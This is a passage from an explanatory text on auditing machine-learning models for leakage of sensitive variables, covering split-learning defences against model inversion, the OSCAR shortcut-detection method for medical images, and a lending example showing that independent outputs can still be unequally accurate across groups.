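Later tests found partial protection. Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, rebuilt handwritten digits from networks trained this way. The digits lost individual features such as their slant but remained coherent. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) tested a stronger attack on small colour photographs and scored how similar the rebuilt pictures were to the originals, with 1 for a perfect copy. The strongest penalty reduced the score from 0.83 to 0.56 and classification accuracy from 71.3% to 69.7%. The rebuilt pictures lost much of their colour but kept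 their structure. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) reports that NoPeek still had some effect against newer attacks, while two rival defences were weak.

All these attackers only observed the activations. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) considers a server that interferes with training, and finds that the penalty fails against such a server unless the penalty is so strong that the network becomes useless for its real task. The paper also compares two networks trained on celebrity photographs, one only to minimise distance correlation and the other to minimise it while keeping the photographs recoverable. Both reached the same low distance correlation, so an auditor who looked only at that value could not have told them apart, yet a decoder could rebuild the photographs from the second network's activations.

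An audit of a penalised model should therefore use a measure with different weaknesses. HSIC with a wide kernel would be a poor choice because it also gives little weight to fine patterns. A flexible classifier or Chatterjee's coefficient would be better.

The audit should also use records that the model wasn't trained on. Training fits the model to its training records, including their accidental patterns, so the distance correlation is likely to be lower on those records than on records of other people from the same population. A classifier used for the audit needs two separate sets of new records, one for training and one for testing.

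### When a network contains a variable but doesn't use it

A high value can also mislead if the auditor measures a network's internal features instead of its output. A network that diagnoses disease from a chest X-ray may encode the patient's sex in those features without using it for the diagnosis.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method for investigating whether the network uses information about sex. OSCAR compares three models: the audited model, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. It divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each model, and combines the rankings over the whole test set. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced model's ranking can explain,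 the audited model is probably using features related to sex.

OSCAR was tested on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. Its correlations changed with how strongly sex and the label were associated in the training data. Reducing the influence of the regions it identified also narrowed the performance gaps between groups. The evidence is correlational, because two models can rely on the same region for different reasons. OSCAR also requires access to the model and enough data to train the other two models.

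Information that a network doesn't use can still matter if other people receive the features. Bingham and colleagues distinguish a variable that some classifier can recover from one that is ordered along a single direction in the features. In one survey dataset, they left age out of the inputs and still found a direction closely correlated with it. Even a simple later model could recover a variable stored this way. By contrast, the third-decimal leak is perfectly recoverable but moves the average score by only 0.001.

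### Independent outputs can still be unfair

Even exact independence doesn't show that a model is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants, 60 of whom would repay. A lender approves the 60 who would repay in group A, and 60 people at random in group B. Approval is independent of group because both approval rates are 60%, but on average only 36 of the 60 people approved in group B would repay.

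| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 60 |
| Approved, would repay | 60 | 36 |
| Refused, would default | 40 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 100% | 52% |

R between decision and group is 0 because the decision leaks nothing about group, so a larger sample or a better measure would not find a leak. But 24 people in group B who would have repaid are refused, compared with none in group A. The auditor can find this by computing R between decision and group for repayers alone, which gives 0.5, or by computing R between group and whether the decision was correct, which gives 0.56.

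Both checks need the true label, which lenders rarely have for people they refused. They also don't cover what happens after the model's decision, such as the interest rate an approved applicant pays.
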